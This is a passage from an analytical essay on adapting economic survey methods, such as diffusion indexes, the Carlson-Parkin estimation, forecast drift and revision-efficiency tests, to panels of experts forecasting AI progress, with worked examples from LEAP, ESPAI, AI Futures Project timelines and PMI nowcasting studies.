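An AI panel would have this problem if it averaged the indices for its three proposed questions. A rise in the share of experts who find unwanted behaviour harder to correct would raise the average as much as an equal rise in the share who use AI for more of their work. Publishing the three indices side by side avoids this.

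### How many, and how much

A diffusion index counts how many people moved in each direction but ignores the size of each change. Suppose eight of ten experts raise their probability of some milestone by 1 percentage point and the other two lower theirs by 20. The PMI formula gives an index of 80, which looks like a large rise in confidence, but the mean probability has fallen by 3.2 points.

For economic data, how much this matters depends on the variable. The average growth of any group can be split as follows:

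average growth = share growing × their average rise − share shrinking × their average fall

If the typical rise and fall stay about the same size from month to month, growth depends mostly on the shares rising and falling, and a diffusion index will track it well. Pinto, Sarte and Sharp (2015) tested this in *Learning About Consumer Uncertainty from Qualitative Surveys*, using official US employment figures for about 264 industries from 1990 to 2014. Monthly employment growth, at annual rates, had a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. The standard deviation was 1.8 points for the part due to how many industries were growing or shrinking, and 0.9 for the part due to how fast they did so. In recessions, however, the size of the changes mattered as much as how many industries were changing.

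*Understanding Diffusion Indexes* (Pinto, 2025) finds that the size of changes in employment dominated both the pandemic collapse and the recovery. Diffusion indexes suit wages poorly even in calm times, because average pay depends mainly on how large the raises are.

A diffusion index probably tracks expert beliefs about AI well in quiet months, as it does employment, and poorly after a breakthrough, as it did employment in the pandemic. Readers most want to know how far opinion has moved after a breakthrough, but if 90 percent of experts answer "up" after both a solid new model and an astonishing one, the index is the same both times.

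### Sampling error and disagreement

Pinto and his co-authors also worked out how precise a diffusion index is. Give every respondent a score of +1 for "up", 0 for "same" and −1 for "down". The average score is the balance B, written as a fraction. The average of the squared scores is the share who did not answer "same", or 1 − S, and the variance is the average square minus the square of the average. For n respondents drawn at random, therefore,

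variance of the balance = (1 − S − B²)/n

For the 132 firms in the Richmond example, this gives a standard error of 6.7 points and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 16 to 42, or 58 to 71 in PMI form. Employment was clearly rising, but the difference between readings of 29 and 35 would mean little.

The Richmond Fed's *Appendix* (2022) uses the formula to give a rule of thumb: with 80 respondents, 70 percent of whom answer "same", a balance counts as different from zero if it is beyond ±6. This test uses 68 percent confidence, so about one reading in three would pass it by chance in a month when nothing had changed. The usual 95 percent standard would require about ±12. PMI panels are also not random samples, so their true errors may be larger than the formula implies.

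Averaging several questions reduces the error less when their errors are correlated. Errors in the orders and production indices are correlated because a firm that reports falling orders will often report falling production too. If two indices each have a standard error of 6 points, their average has a standard error of 4.2 if they are uncorrelated and 5.7 if their correlation is 0.8. In the Richmond Fed's *What do Diffusion Indices Tell Us?* (2019), the correlation between shipments and new orders accounts for a large part of the uncertainty in the bank's own composite.

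The expression 1 − S − B² also measures disagreement. If half the respondents answer "up" and half "down", the balance is 0 and the measure is 1, its maximum. If everyone answers "same", both are 0. Using the Michigan consumer survey, Pinto and colleagues found that disagreement among households had risen steadily since about 2000. In the published version, Pinto, Sarte and Sharp's *The Information Content and Statistical Properties of Diffusion Indexes* (2020), it was highest in 2014, six years after the financial crisis. Agreement can also reflect bad conditions, as when disagreement among industries over employment reached a record low during the crisis because nearly all of them were cutting jobs.

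An AI panel should publish this figure next to the index, because a reading of 50 could mean that nobody has changed their mind or that equal numbers have changed their minds in opposite directions.

### Recovering the average change

In 1975 the economists John Carlson and Michael Parkin published a way to estimate the average change using only the three shares. They wanted to know how much inflation British households expected, but the available poll asked only whether prices would go up, stay the same or go down.

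Their method assumes that each respondent has a particular change x in mind, and that these changes follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Respondents answer "up" if x is above a threshold τ, "down" if it is below −τ, and "same" otherwise. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With the shares written as fractions,

D = Φ((−τ − m)/s)

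1 − U = Φ((τ − m)/s)

Now let a be the point on the standard normal curve with a share D below it, and b the point with a share 1 − U below it. Any statistics table gives both, and they satisfy

a = (−τ − m)/s

b = (τ − m)/s

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b − a = 2τ/s, and adding them gives a + b = −2m/s. Solving for the two unknowns,

s = 2τ/(b − a)

m = −τ(a + b)/(b − a)

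For the 132 firms, a is −0.88 and b is 0.06, so m is about 0.88τ. If firms call any change of less than 1 percent "the same", employment grew by an average of about 0.9 percent.

Outsiders rarely know τ. Carlson and Parkin assumed that it never changed and chose the value that made average expected inflation equal to average actual inflation over the whole period. This makes respondents right on average by construction, so the results cannot show whether households are systematically too high or too low. An AI survey could not set τ this way for a question such as when HLMI will arrive, because there are no past outcomes to match. The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, equally wide in both directions. It fails if nobody answers "down", because a is then minus infinity. This could easily happen in a small panel of AI experts after a strong model release.

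### LEAP's answers as an index

LEAP can be used to test the method because it asked about the importance of AI by 2040 twice, and panelists gave full probabilities both times. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that between the two waves, 15 percent of participants raised their expected level on the Technological Richter Scale by more than one point, 11 percent lowered it by more than one point and 74 percent stayed within one point. If those who stayed within one point count as "same", the PMI index is 15 + 74/2 = 52 and the balance is 15 − 11 = +4.

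The threshold τ is known here to be exactly one level. With 11 percent below −τ and 85 percent below τ, a is −1.227 and b is 1.036. The mean change is therefore 0.190/2.263, or 0.08, and the standard deviation is 0.88. LEAP directly measured changes of +0.20 for experts and +0.39 for superforecasters, so the Carlson-Parkin estimate is less than half of the experts' rise.

Much of the gap may come from which respondents the published shares cover. The institute's post introduces the results with the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, but the same sentence also gives the public's change, +0.07, and the next refers only to "participants". If the shares cover only the 264, their average rise must have been between 0.20 and 0.24, since at most 60 of them were superforecasters. Normally distributed changes with that mean would have produced a balance of about +10, not +4.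 If the shares also cover, say, 1,000 members of the public, the average rise for everyone is about 0.10. Because the published shares are rounded to whole percentages, the Carlson-Parkin estimate could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.10, and the top of that range matches this average. This suggests that the shares include the public, but doesn't prove it.

The other explanation is that the changes were not normally distributed. Under the normal curve, the 74 percent who stayed within one point would have risen by an average of only 0.03. If the shares do cover only the 264, an average rise of about 0.2 in this middle group would close the gap. That is plausible because the index counts a panelist who raises her expected level by 0.2 as "same". A few very large upward moves among the 15 percent would have a similar effect.

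This loss of information can hide a change in opinion. For 264 people, the standard error of the balance is 3.1 points, so +4 is statistically indistinguishable from no change. An analyst who had only the three shares for these people would have concluded that opinion had not changed, even though the direct measurement clearly detected the experts' rise.

The width of the "same" band also affects the index. Suppose changes are normally distributed with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.88. A band of one level either side of zero gives an index of about 55, while a band of a tenth of a level gives 59. Either band is reasonable, but switching from one to the other between waves would move the index by four points even if the distribution of changes stayed the same.

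### When to use an index for expert beliefs

A diffusion index suits questions where experts can easily tell the direction of a change but cannot give a figure or are not allowed to, such as the proposed question about AI's share of their own work. These questions take seconds to answer, so organisers could ask them more often and ask more people. They also detect small but widespread shifts well, such as most of a panel becoming slightly more confident.

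Full probability forecasts are better when the size of a revision matters, when the panel is small, or when someone will later score the answers. They are also the only way to see how likely forecasters think extreme outcomes are. In 2026 LEAP's experts gave a 24 percent chance that AI will be a technology of the millennium by 2040 and an 11 percent chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35 percent chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture, which an index of 52 would not show. The index also leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty.

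An organiser who collects probabilities can later calculate an index from them with any threshold, but cannot recover the probabilities from an index without assumptions like Carlson and Parkin's. LEAP should therefore keep asking for probabilities on its main questions. It could add a few "up, same or down" questions between the waves that repeat the main ones, then use the repeated forecasts to measure how large a change its panelists still call "the same". That measurement would replace the weakest assumption in the Carlson-Parkin method.

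## Separating a change of mind from the passing of time

Some of the change in a panel's answers comes from the passing of time. When a survey asks when an event will happen, answers can shift between waves even if respondents have learned only that it has not happened yet.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 an expert spreads her forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) evenly over the forty years to 2067. Each year gets 2.5 percent, so her median is 2047 and her chance of arrival by 2040 is 13 × 2.5, or 32.5 percent. After two uneventful years, she rules out 2027 and 2028 and spreads the full 100 percent evenly over the remaining 38 years. Her median is now 2048 and her chance of arrival by 2040 is 11/38, or 28.9 percent. An organiser who saw only the two answers might report that she had become more sceptical.

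The same calculation works for any forecast. If F(T) is the chance she first gave to arrival by date T, and time t has come without arrival, then

new chance by T = (F(T) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

How fast the median recedes depends on the shape of the original forecast. If an expert thinks HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already, her median is always the same number of years away, so it recedes by a full year every year. The median recedes even faster for someone who thinks HLMI will come either soon or much later, like the third expert in the table, who spreads half of her probability evenly over the ten years to 2037 and the other half evenly over the fifty years after that.

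| Forecast at the start of 2027 | Median in 2027 | Median in 2029 | Chance by 2040, in 2027 and 2029 | Chance within ten years, in 2027 and 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 2027 to 2067 | 2047 | 2048 | 32.5%, 28.9% | 25.0%, 26.3% |
| Same chance every year | 2047 | 2049 | 36.3%, 31.7% | 29.3%, 29.3% |
| Soon or much later | 2037 | 2042 | 53.0%, 47.8% | 50.0%, 46.7% |

None of these experts has made a mistake. The first gave a 5 percent chance that HLMI would arrive in 2027 or 2028, and if it had, her chance of arrival by 2040 would have jumped to 100 percent. Averaged over both outcomes, her forecast does not change, since 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 28.9 is 32.5. But researchers only ask experts when HLMI will arrive while it has not yet arrived, so the chances respondents give tend to drift down.

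Because of drift, respondents can also change their minds without the date changing. ESPAI's combined date for HLMI stayed near 2060 from 2016 to 2022, though a constant yearly chance of HLMI would have pushed it back by six years. Unless the difference was sampling noise, the 2022 respondents expected faster progress toward HLMI than the 2016 respondents did, by roughly enough to offset the six years that had passed without it.

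### Set dates and moving dates

Most of LEAP's questions are fixed-event, such as how important AI will be by 2040. ESPAI's questions about a set number of years ahead, such as the chance of HLMI within ten years, are fixed-horizon. ZEW's six-month outlook for the German economy is also fixed-horizon, while an SPF forecast of growth in a particular year is a fixed-event forecast that the panel revises every quarter.

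To correct a fixed-event question about arrival, the organiser takes each panelist's earlier forecast, rescales it to remove the time that has passed, and compares it with the new answer. The difference is the change of mind. This requires the probability the panelist gave to arrival between the two waves, so a question that asks only about 2040 is not enough. LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes closer. The Forecasting Research Institute reports an expert median of 25 percent by 2039, assuming the panel recognises AGI before 2100. Without that assumption, the figure is about 20 percent over thirteen years. If that probability is spread evenly, nine months without AGI should lower the forecast by about one point. That is too small to detect with this panel between two waves, but it would add up over a few years.

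ESPAI's fixed-horizon answers have a different problem, because "within ten years" meant 2032 in the 2022 wave and 2033 in the 2023 wave. The organisers could compare the two waves' probability curves at 2033, after removing the elapsed year from the 2022 curves.

The Technological Richter Scale question needs no such correction because it asks for AI's level in 2040 and stays on the questionnaire whichever milestones arrive. Panelists who thought AI was progressing on schedule had no reason to change their answers, so the experts' rise of 0.20 means that developments over the nine months surprised them. By contrast, if AI's importance grows every year, answers to a question about its level ten years ahead would rise at every wave even if no one changed their mind. The proposed quarterly question about AI's effect on society over the next ten years has this flaw, which is one reason its normal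 reading could be well above 50. Asking about a set year once a year would show how much of the reading comes from the moving window.

Forecasters also disagree less as the date they are forecasting for approaches. By November, most of the year's growth is already in the statistics, so they can differ only about the rest. The same is true of LEAP's spring 2026 question about the longest software task AI would manage by the end of the year. If panelists' answers to such a question converge, that doesn't show that their views of AI have converged.

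### Predictable revisions

After removing the drift, an organiser can ask whether the remaining revisions are sensible, and economists have tests for this. Suppose a forecaster lowers her 2027 growth forecast by 0.2 percentage points in each of three successive quarters. A reader could have guessed the third cut from the first two, and the forecaster would have done better to make the whole cut at once.

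Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this idea into a test. If a forecast uses all the information available at the time, later revisions should not correlate with earlier ones. He tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests.

*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments from 1978 to 1982. It found that forecasters processed news slowly, which fits a dislike of large, rapid changes, and that they may also have moved towards the consensus. An AI researcher who shares this dislike and has publicly predicted a milestone for 2045 might move her forecast to 2042 and then to 2039, even though she already believes it will come in 2035.

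Drift would produce a false positive on this test. The first expert in the table lowers her estimate of the chance of arrival by 2040 from 32.5 to 28.9 percent, and then to 25.0 percent after two more quiet years. The second cut was predictable from the first, even though she has not been slow to react to anything.

The other standard test uses outcomes, and applies to the average of a panel. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, relate the error in the average forecast to its latest revision:

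outcome − average forecast = c + β × (latest revision of the average forecast)

Suppose all forecasters expect inflation of 2 percent, and news arrives that justifies a forecast of 3 percent. Each quarter, half of those who have missed the news learn of it and update. After one quarter the average forecast has risen by 0.5 to 2.5, which is 0.5 too low. After two quarters it has risen by another 0.25 to 2.75, which is 0.25 too low. The remaining error always equals the latest revision, so β, the error per point of revision, is 1. If a share λ of forecasters misses the news each quarter, β = λ/(1 − λ). A β of zero means the average forecast adjusts fully at once, and a negative β means forecasters overreact on average.

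Coibion and Gorodnichenko found evidence of slow updating throughout their data on professional forecasters and other groups in the US and abroad. For the SPF's inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, they strongly rejected the hypothesis that forecasters are rational and fully informed.

Economists agree less about individual forecasters. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) cites a 2020 finding by Bordalo and colleagues that individuals typically overreact to news even though their average forecast underreacts. Both can be true. Suppose the news justifies a rise of 1 point, but one forecaster's private information suggests +3 and another's suggests −1. These signals are unreliable and deserve a weight of 0.3, but both forecasters give them 0.5. They change their forecasts by +1.5 and −0.5, so each overreacts, but their average rises by only 0.5 instead of 1. In a Boston Fed paper, Fuhrer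 concluded instead that individual respondents to the SPF, its euro-area counterpart and the Michigan survey all underreact significantly to new information.

The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes a related problem, in which the average forecast can fail a test of efficiency even when every forecaster makes good use of the partial information she has. An AI panel should therefore publish individual answers under anonymous numbers, as the SPF does, so that outsiders can test each forecaster as well as the average. AI experts' evidence is mostly public, so if their average moved slowly, inattention or reluctance to change a public position would be a likelier cause than scattered information.

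### How many waves the tests need

Two survey waves give only one revision per panelist, with no other revision to compare it with. The Technological Richter Scale question had been asked in two waves as of May 2026. A third wave would give each panelist two revisions, which is enough to estimate how much of the movement is noise.

If a panelist answers too high in the second wave by chance, her first revision will be too large and her second too small. If answers contained only this kind of noise, successive revisions would have a correlation of −0.5, whereas a real change of mind persists. Sarma and colleagues expect LEAP's repeated questions to help distinguish genuine updating from noise, and comparing successive revisions is one way to do it. Individual changes on the Technological Richter Scale had a variance of about 0.8. If the covariance between a panelist's first and second revisions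 were −0.3, noise would account for twice its size, or 0.6, and real changes of mind for only 0.2. If panelists update slowly, the covariance will be higher and this method will underestimate the noise.

Testing whether the panel as a whole is slow to react to news takes far longer, because each wave adds only one revision of the average. If half the panel misses the news each time, as in the inflation example, successive revisions have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting this at the 5 percent level with 80 percent probability takes about 29 pairs of revisions, or 31 waves of the same question. If only 30 percent miss the news, it takes 87 waves. LEAP took nine months to repeat its first question, and at that pace a three-year run would yield four readings of the question and two pairs of revisions.

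*Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) proposes pooling the forecasts of several events when each series is short. Ten questions that LEAP repeated every quarter for three years would give 100 pairs of revisions. However, a single model release would move most of the answers together. If the revisions to any two questions had a correlation of 0.6, the 100 pairs would be equivalent to only about 24 independent pairs. The panel would need 15 quarterly waves, or three and a half years, slightly longer than LEAP's planned run.

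The Coibion-Gorodnichenko test is even harder to apply to AI because it needs outcomes. An organiser would have to ask each question at least twice before it resolves, and would need dozens of resolved questions because all revisions to one question share one outcome. Questions about the next year or two could provide enough outcomes, but a question about when HLMI will arrive can't resolve until it does. Of the two tests, a panel can therefore use only the Nordhaus test for long-range beliefs.

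### Two forecasters who publish their dates

A few forecasters have publicly revised their dates often enough to show how drift, news and method mix. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for AGI, which the group now defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, 2028 when the scenario came out, and December 2030 by January 2026. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland's median moved from 2031 to January 2035.

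Both then reversed direction, and their medians were about a year and a half earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April. The table splits these moves, in years, into drift and change of mind, assuming a constant yearly chance. It follows the project's convention of reading "2028" as the middle of that year.

| Forecaster and period | Move in median | Drift | Change of mind |
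|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, December 2022 to January 2025 | 0 | +2.1 | −2.1 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2025 to January 2026 | +2.5 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| Lifland, April 2025 to January 2026 | +3.5 | +0.8 | +2.7 |
| Both, January to April 2026 | −1.5 | +0.2 | −1.7 |

Kokotajlo therefore changed his mind more during the two years when his forecast stayed the same than he did in 2025, when his delay made headlines. But the split between a change of mind and the passing of time depends on the assumed shape of his forecast. If his 2025 forecast had the "soon or much later" shape, his median would have moved about two years later in nine months without any news, leaving little of the delay to explain.

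In November 2025 he explained the delay by saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. Part of it also came from reasoning differently about old evidence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the group's new model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to help less with research before that point. An organiser who wants to know whether the world surprised her panel should treat changes of method separately, and she would have to ask panelists for their reasons to identify them.

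Newspapers made the delay look bigger by comparing the scenario's 2027, which was its authors' most likely year, with Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030. That comparison gives a delay of almost four years, but his median had moved by two and a half.

Lifland's earlier record looks like the pattern that Nordhaus found. From 2021 to April 2025 his median went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031, five moves in the same direction. If each move were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way only one time in sixteen. Real surprises may have come in a row, as GPT-4 and then the coding agents did, and six dates are too few to tell whether that explains the pattern. But he attributes the mid-2024 move at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines, which is the drift towards consensus that Nordhaus and Durlauf suspected. He also wrote that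 he had forgotten exactly why he made that move and the one before it. LEAP asks panelists for their reasons when they make their forecasts, so they will not have to rely on memory.

The reversal in April 2026 was mostly a response to new information. METR's measurements showed that the length of software tasks AI could complete was growing faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The group also compared events with its scenario and found them moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed. This comparison gives a clear meaning to "on schedule", and a panel could copy it by asking members to write down what they expect to see before the next wave.

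Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter timelines in August. They also redefined their forecasts to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it. That change alone would bring the date forward for any forecaster who had been allowing for such action.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. The term refers roughly to AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The median moved about a year or more earlier in under three months, whereas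 the passing of time alone would have moved it slightly later.

Their main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

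One of Lifland and colleagues' methods for updating was the drift calculation on a larger scale. They ran their model many times and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, just as an expert in 2029 removes the years that have passed without HLMI. In those futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

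The weak point is that Lifland and colleagues had thought the model's surviving futures very unlikely. Such a large surprise may mean that progress is fast, or that the model has an error that also affects its later predictions. They looked for errors in the model and reached no firm conclusion. Their revision also depends heavily on one report with a wide range. If LEAP's experts read the same report before their next survey wave, a jump in the panel's average would reflect several hundred reactions to a single piece of evidence.

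## What the economic surveys have predicted

Economists have spent decades checking business surveys against official data, but nobody can yet check forecasts of human-level AI against outcomes. The surveys are good at describing the current quarter before official figures come out, somewhat helpful for forecasting the next two to four quarters, and poor at warning of recessions.

### Describing the current quarter

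The US government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, while ISM publishes its manufacturing PMI on the first business day of every month. Koenig (2002), in *Using the Purchasing Managers’ Index to Assess the Economy’s Strength*, measured how much of the official figure the PMI reveals in advance. For late 1983 to early 2002, the best-fitting line was

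GDP growth = 0.27 × (PMI − 39.6) + 0.06 × (change in PMI since last quarter)

Growth is in percent at an annual rate. The last term is not statistically significant, so each additional point on the PMI corresponds to about a quarter of a percentage point of GDP growth, and a PMI of about 40 corresponds to zero growth. Koenig fitted similar lines for factory output and for the whole period since 1948.

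| | Factory output, 1948–2002 | Factory output, 1983–2002 | GDP, 1948–2002 | GDP, 1983–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI at which growth is zero | 47.8 | 46.6 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| Share of variation explained | 65% | 45% | 47% | 33% |
| Typical error, in points of growth | 5.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

Both the share explained and the error are lower for the later period because GDP growth had become less variable. The GDP figures imply that from 1983 someone who always guessed average growth would have been off by about 2.3 points in a typical quarter. Using the PMI cut that to 1.9, which still leaves a wide margin. *November ISM Report* (Smith, 2026) gives a PMI of 55.4 for November 2026. In a quarter with that average, Koenig's line would put GDP growth at 4.3 percent, with a usual range of error from about 0.5 to 8 percent.

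Forecasters also have other early data, such as the monthly jobs report, so Koenig tested whether the PMI adds anything to them. He predicted GDP growth from 1980 to early 2002 using the last two PMI readings and the first available figures for jobs, retail sales and industrial production, before later revisions. The PMI still helped, but this time through its latest change instead of its level. A four-point rise in the last month of a quarter added about one percentage point to the growth forecast. Koenig's explanation is that the PMI picks up a late acceleration or slowdown that the first official figures miss.

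The PMI improved accuracy only slightly. The typical error was 1.5 points with it and, by a rough calculation from Koenig's coefficients, about 1.6 without it.

Later studies also find that the PMI's main advantage is timing. Lahiri and Monokroussos (2013), in *Nowcasting US GDP*, added ISM's indices to models that already used many monthly data series. The indices improved estimates of current-quarter growth at the start of the month, when they came out ahead of the other indicators. ISM's newer services index also became increasingly useful, as one would expect with manufacturing shrinking as a share of output. Tsuchiya (2012), in *Is the Purchasing Managers' Index useful for assessing the economy's strength?*, looked only at direction and found that the PMI helped predict whether industrial production would rise or fall.

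*The Forecasting Power of the ifo Business Survey* (Lehmann 2022) reviewed 93 studies published between 1997 and 2021. Two of them tracked forecasts of German GDP through the quarter as new data arrived. At the beginning of the quarter, models using ifo's business climate or expectations had the smallest errors. They lost this advantage once the statistical office published the first industrial production figure for the quarter, which gave better forecasts. One of the two studies got its best results by combining industrial production with an ifo indicator, so the survey was still useful after the official figure was out.

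Surveys are also supposed to have an advantage because they are hardly revised, whereas official figures can change for years. The German studies differ on how much this matters. For GDP, one found that ifo's performance was the same with first or revised official data. For industrial production, another found that ifo's indicators forecast extremely well with revised data but lost their short-term value when the researcher used only the figures available at the time. Testing a survey on revised data can therefore overstate how useful it would have been.

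Whether a survey asks about levels or changes also affects what it can describe. The Tankan asks about levels, and its balance for large non-manufacturers hardly moved between March 2024 and September 2025, although Japan's GDP fell in at least two of those quarters. The balance may have been accurate, since profitable firms can call business good in a quarter when output dips, but no one could have used it to detect the falls in GDP.

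The same problem may explain some of the disagreement about ifo. If output is 3 percent below its trend but growing fast, many firms will still call their situation poor. Their answers will seem wrong to a researcher who compares them with growth, but right to one who compares them with the gap between output and trend. Lehmann argues that the comparison with the gap suits ifo's questions better, and that few studies discuss the difference.

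### Forecasting the next few quarters

In Lehmann's review, 10 of the 12 studies of GDP found ifo's indicators to be good predictors. For industrial production, five studies were favourable, four unfavourable and one mixed. Lehmann works at the ifo Institute and counts studies instead of pooling their forecast errors, so the tally is only a rough guide, but he reports the unfavourable results in detail. In one study, ifo's expectations forecast GDP less accurately than the OECD's leading indicator. In another, two ifo indicators for West German manufacturing did worse than a model that used only past GDP.

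ifo's expectations predicted the next quarter better than industrial production did, even after the official production figure was out. This is plausible because last month's output is a weak guide to next quarter, while firms know their plans and order books. Lehmann and Reif compared ifo with the German PMI and found that both were useful for predicting the current quarter and that ifo was slightly better for the next.

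The comparison between ifo and ZEW is the most relevant for expert panels because ifo surveys companies and ZEW surveys outside analysts. Hüfner and Schröder (2002), in *Forecasting Economic Activity in Germany*, tested both on industrial production from January 1994 to March 2002. They estimated each model on earlier months and used it to forecast later ones. ZEW's indicator did better over the whole period, especially six to twelve months ahead, while ifo's expectations were better up to three months ahead. ZEW's indicator also moved about a month before ifo's, and ifo's about a month before the PMI. In a German-language article, *Prognosegehalt von ifo-Geschäftserwartungen und ZEW-Konjunkturerwartungen*, they attributed the analysts' lead to differences in how the two groups form expectations.

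This suggests that outsiders who rely on public information can forecast as well as insiders, and further ahead. But the evidence is fragile. ZEW published Hüfner and Schröder's paper, and ifo's expectations did better in the shorter period from 1998 to 2002. Lehmann reports that Benner and Meier then used the same indicators and period as Hüfner and Schröder with a slightly different model and found ifo better, though the difference was not statistically significant. If a change of model can reverse the ranking, the two surveys are probably about equally good, which is still encouraging for a panel of outside experts.

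Firms do less well at forecasting their own conditions. Kaido found that firms in the Tankan survey tend to expect conditions to return to normal sooner than they do. Large manufacturers' March 2026 outlook pointed to a slowdown, but firms typically expect one whenever business is good.

Professional forecasters also become less accurate the further ahead they predict. The SPF's forecasters answer in the middle of a quarter, when they already have a month of data on jobs and sales. They have nothing like that for a quarter a year away, so most of them forecast close to average growth, and a simple rule can do nearly as well. Still, Kim, Kim and Swanson (2021) found strong evidence that predictions from the SPF and the Livingston Survey, an older survey of American economists, improved statistical models' GDP forecasts.

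A clear failure came in 2017, when ISM's index and several consumer confidence surveys were unusually high. According to IHS Markit's *Successful use of ‘soft data’ in nowcast models* (2018), many models that relied on them predicted annualised growth of 4 percent or more for the second half of the year. Growth for the full year was 2.3 percent. IHS Markit had a commercial interest because it sold a rival PMI, and the full-year figure exaggerates the error, since growth in the second half was nearer 3 percent. But the models' predictions were still too high. Koenig's line was also too high, converting the ISM index's average of nearly 59 in those six months into growth of about 5 percent.

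ABN AMRO's *US – ISM and Manufacturing PMI divergence* is a more neutral comparison, since the Dutch bank sells neither index. It finds that the two American PMIs often disagree in a given month, that both predict factory output reasonably well, and that S&P Global's has done somewhat better since the pandemic.

The PMI also helped predict the Federal Reserve's decisions. Using data from 1988 to 2002, Koenig found that a PMI five points higher was associated with an interest rate target a quarter of a percentage point higher three months later, and a full point higher in the long run, after accounting for inflation, unemployment and job growth. He adds that the Fed may have been responding to other information that moves with the PMI.

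### Calling recessions

German studies of turning points reach two conclusions, depending on the method. Judged with hindsight, ifo's business climate does well. One study in Lehmann's review found that it turned on average 1.3 quarters before GDP. Another tested the old rule of thumb that three monthly falls in a row mark the start of a downturn and three rises the start of a recovery, and found few wrong signals. That is a good result, because if the index moved at random, one month in eight would complete a run of three falls.

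Researchers had much worse results when they tried to forecast turning points than when they identified them in hindsight, because later data make it easy to tell whether a dip was the start of a recession or a pause. One study judged ifo's indicators unsuitable except at very short range. Another found that some official and financial data, such as long-term interest rates, did as well or better.

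Recessions are also rare, so even a good indicator produces many false alarms. Suppose that the economy is in recession for 10 months out of 100, and that an indicator sounds an alarm in nine of those 10 months and in one of every ten other months. Half of its 18 alarms will be false, so an alarm implies only a 50 percent chance of recession, even though the indicator classifies 90 percent of months correctly.

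In August 2008, the SPF's forecasters failed to recognise a recession that had begun eight months earlier. Their median forecast still had GDP growing in the fourth quarter, when it fell at an annual rate of more than 8 percent. In late 2022 they put nearly even odds on GDP falling in the following quarter, and it grew, though one event cannot show that those odds were wrong.

### Three years below 50

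The PMI gave a similar false alarm from late 2022. From November 2022 to December 2025, ISM's manufacturing index was below 50 in all but a few months, while GDP grew by 2 to 3 percent a year. When the index fell to a three-year low in the summer of 2023, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies considered the sector "still mired in recession" (Daniel 2023, *American manufacturing just slumped to its lowest level in 3 years*). *Manufacturing Slowdown in Hot Economy*, an early 2024 blog post from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), noted that the previous spells below 50 this long had come around the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

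The index was about right for factories. Haver Analytics reports that US industrial production in August 2025 was still 0.3 percent below its October 2022 level. Koenig's line for factory output, fitted two decades earlier, implies a similarly small decline of about 0.4 percent a year for the June 2023 reading of 46.0.

Koenig's line for GDP did not point to a recession either. At a PMI of 46.0 it gives growth of 1.7 percent, which was too low but correctly positive. The mistake was to treat 50, the neutral point for manufacturers, as a threshold for the whole economy. ISM (2019) had warned against this when its manufacturing index fell to 49.1 in August 2019. It converted that reading into GDP growth of 1.8 percent, and its services index for the same month into 2.7 percent. Weighting the two by manufacturing's 12 percent share of the economy and the remaining 88 percent gives growth of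 about 2.6 percent.

ISM later raised its threshold from 42.3 to 47.5, which shows how hard it is to set one. Under the old threshold, no month of the long spell counted as a contraction of the whole economy. ISM presumably chose the new threshold to fit the data better, but under it the June 2023 reading would count as a contraction, although GDP was growing at the time.

Analysts have suggested two other rules. ASME's blog notes that the index fell below 45 in every recession since the 1970s but stayed above that level in the recent slump. An anonymous writer at the economics blog Angry Bear prefers to use the manufacturing and services indices together. The blog's *The Household Survey isn’t the only data series sending up caution flares* finds several false signals in the manufacturing index since about 2000, but only one month, in 2022, when both indices were below 50 without a recession.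 Its *ISM manufacturing index in January the strongest since 2022* mentions another false signal, in 2015 and 2016.

Both rules fit the past well, but they have had few tests. ISM has published a services index for under thirty years, a period with only three American recessions. Someone looking after the fact can find several rules that fit three recessions, and they will not all predict the fourth.

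### Gloomy households that kept spending

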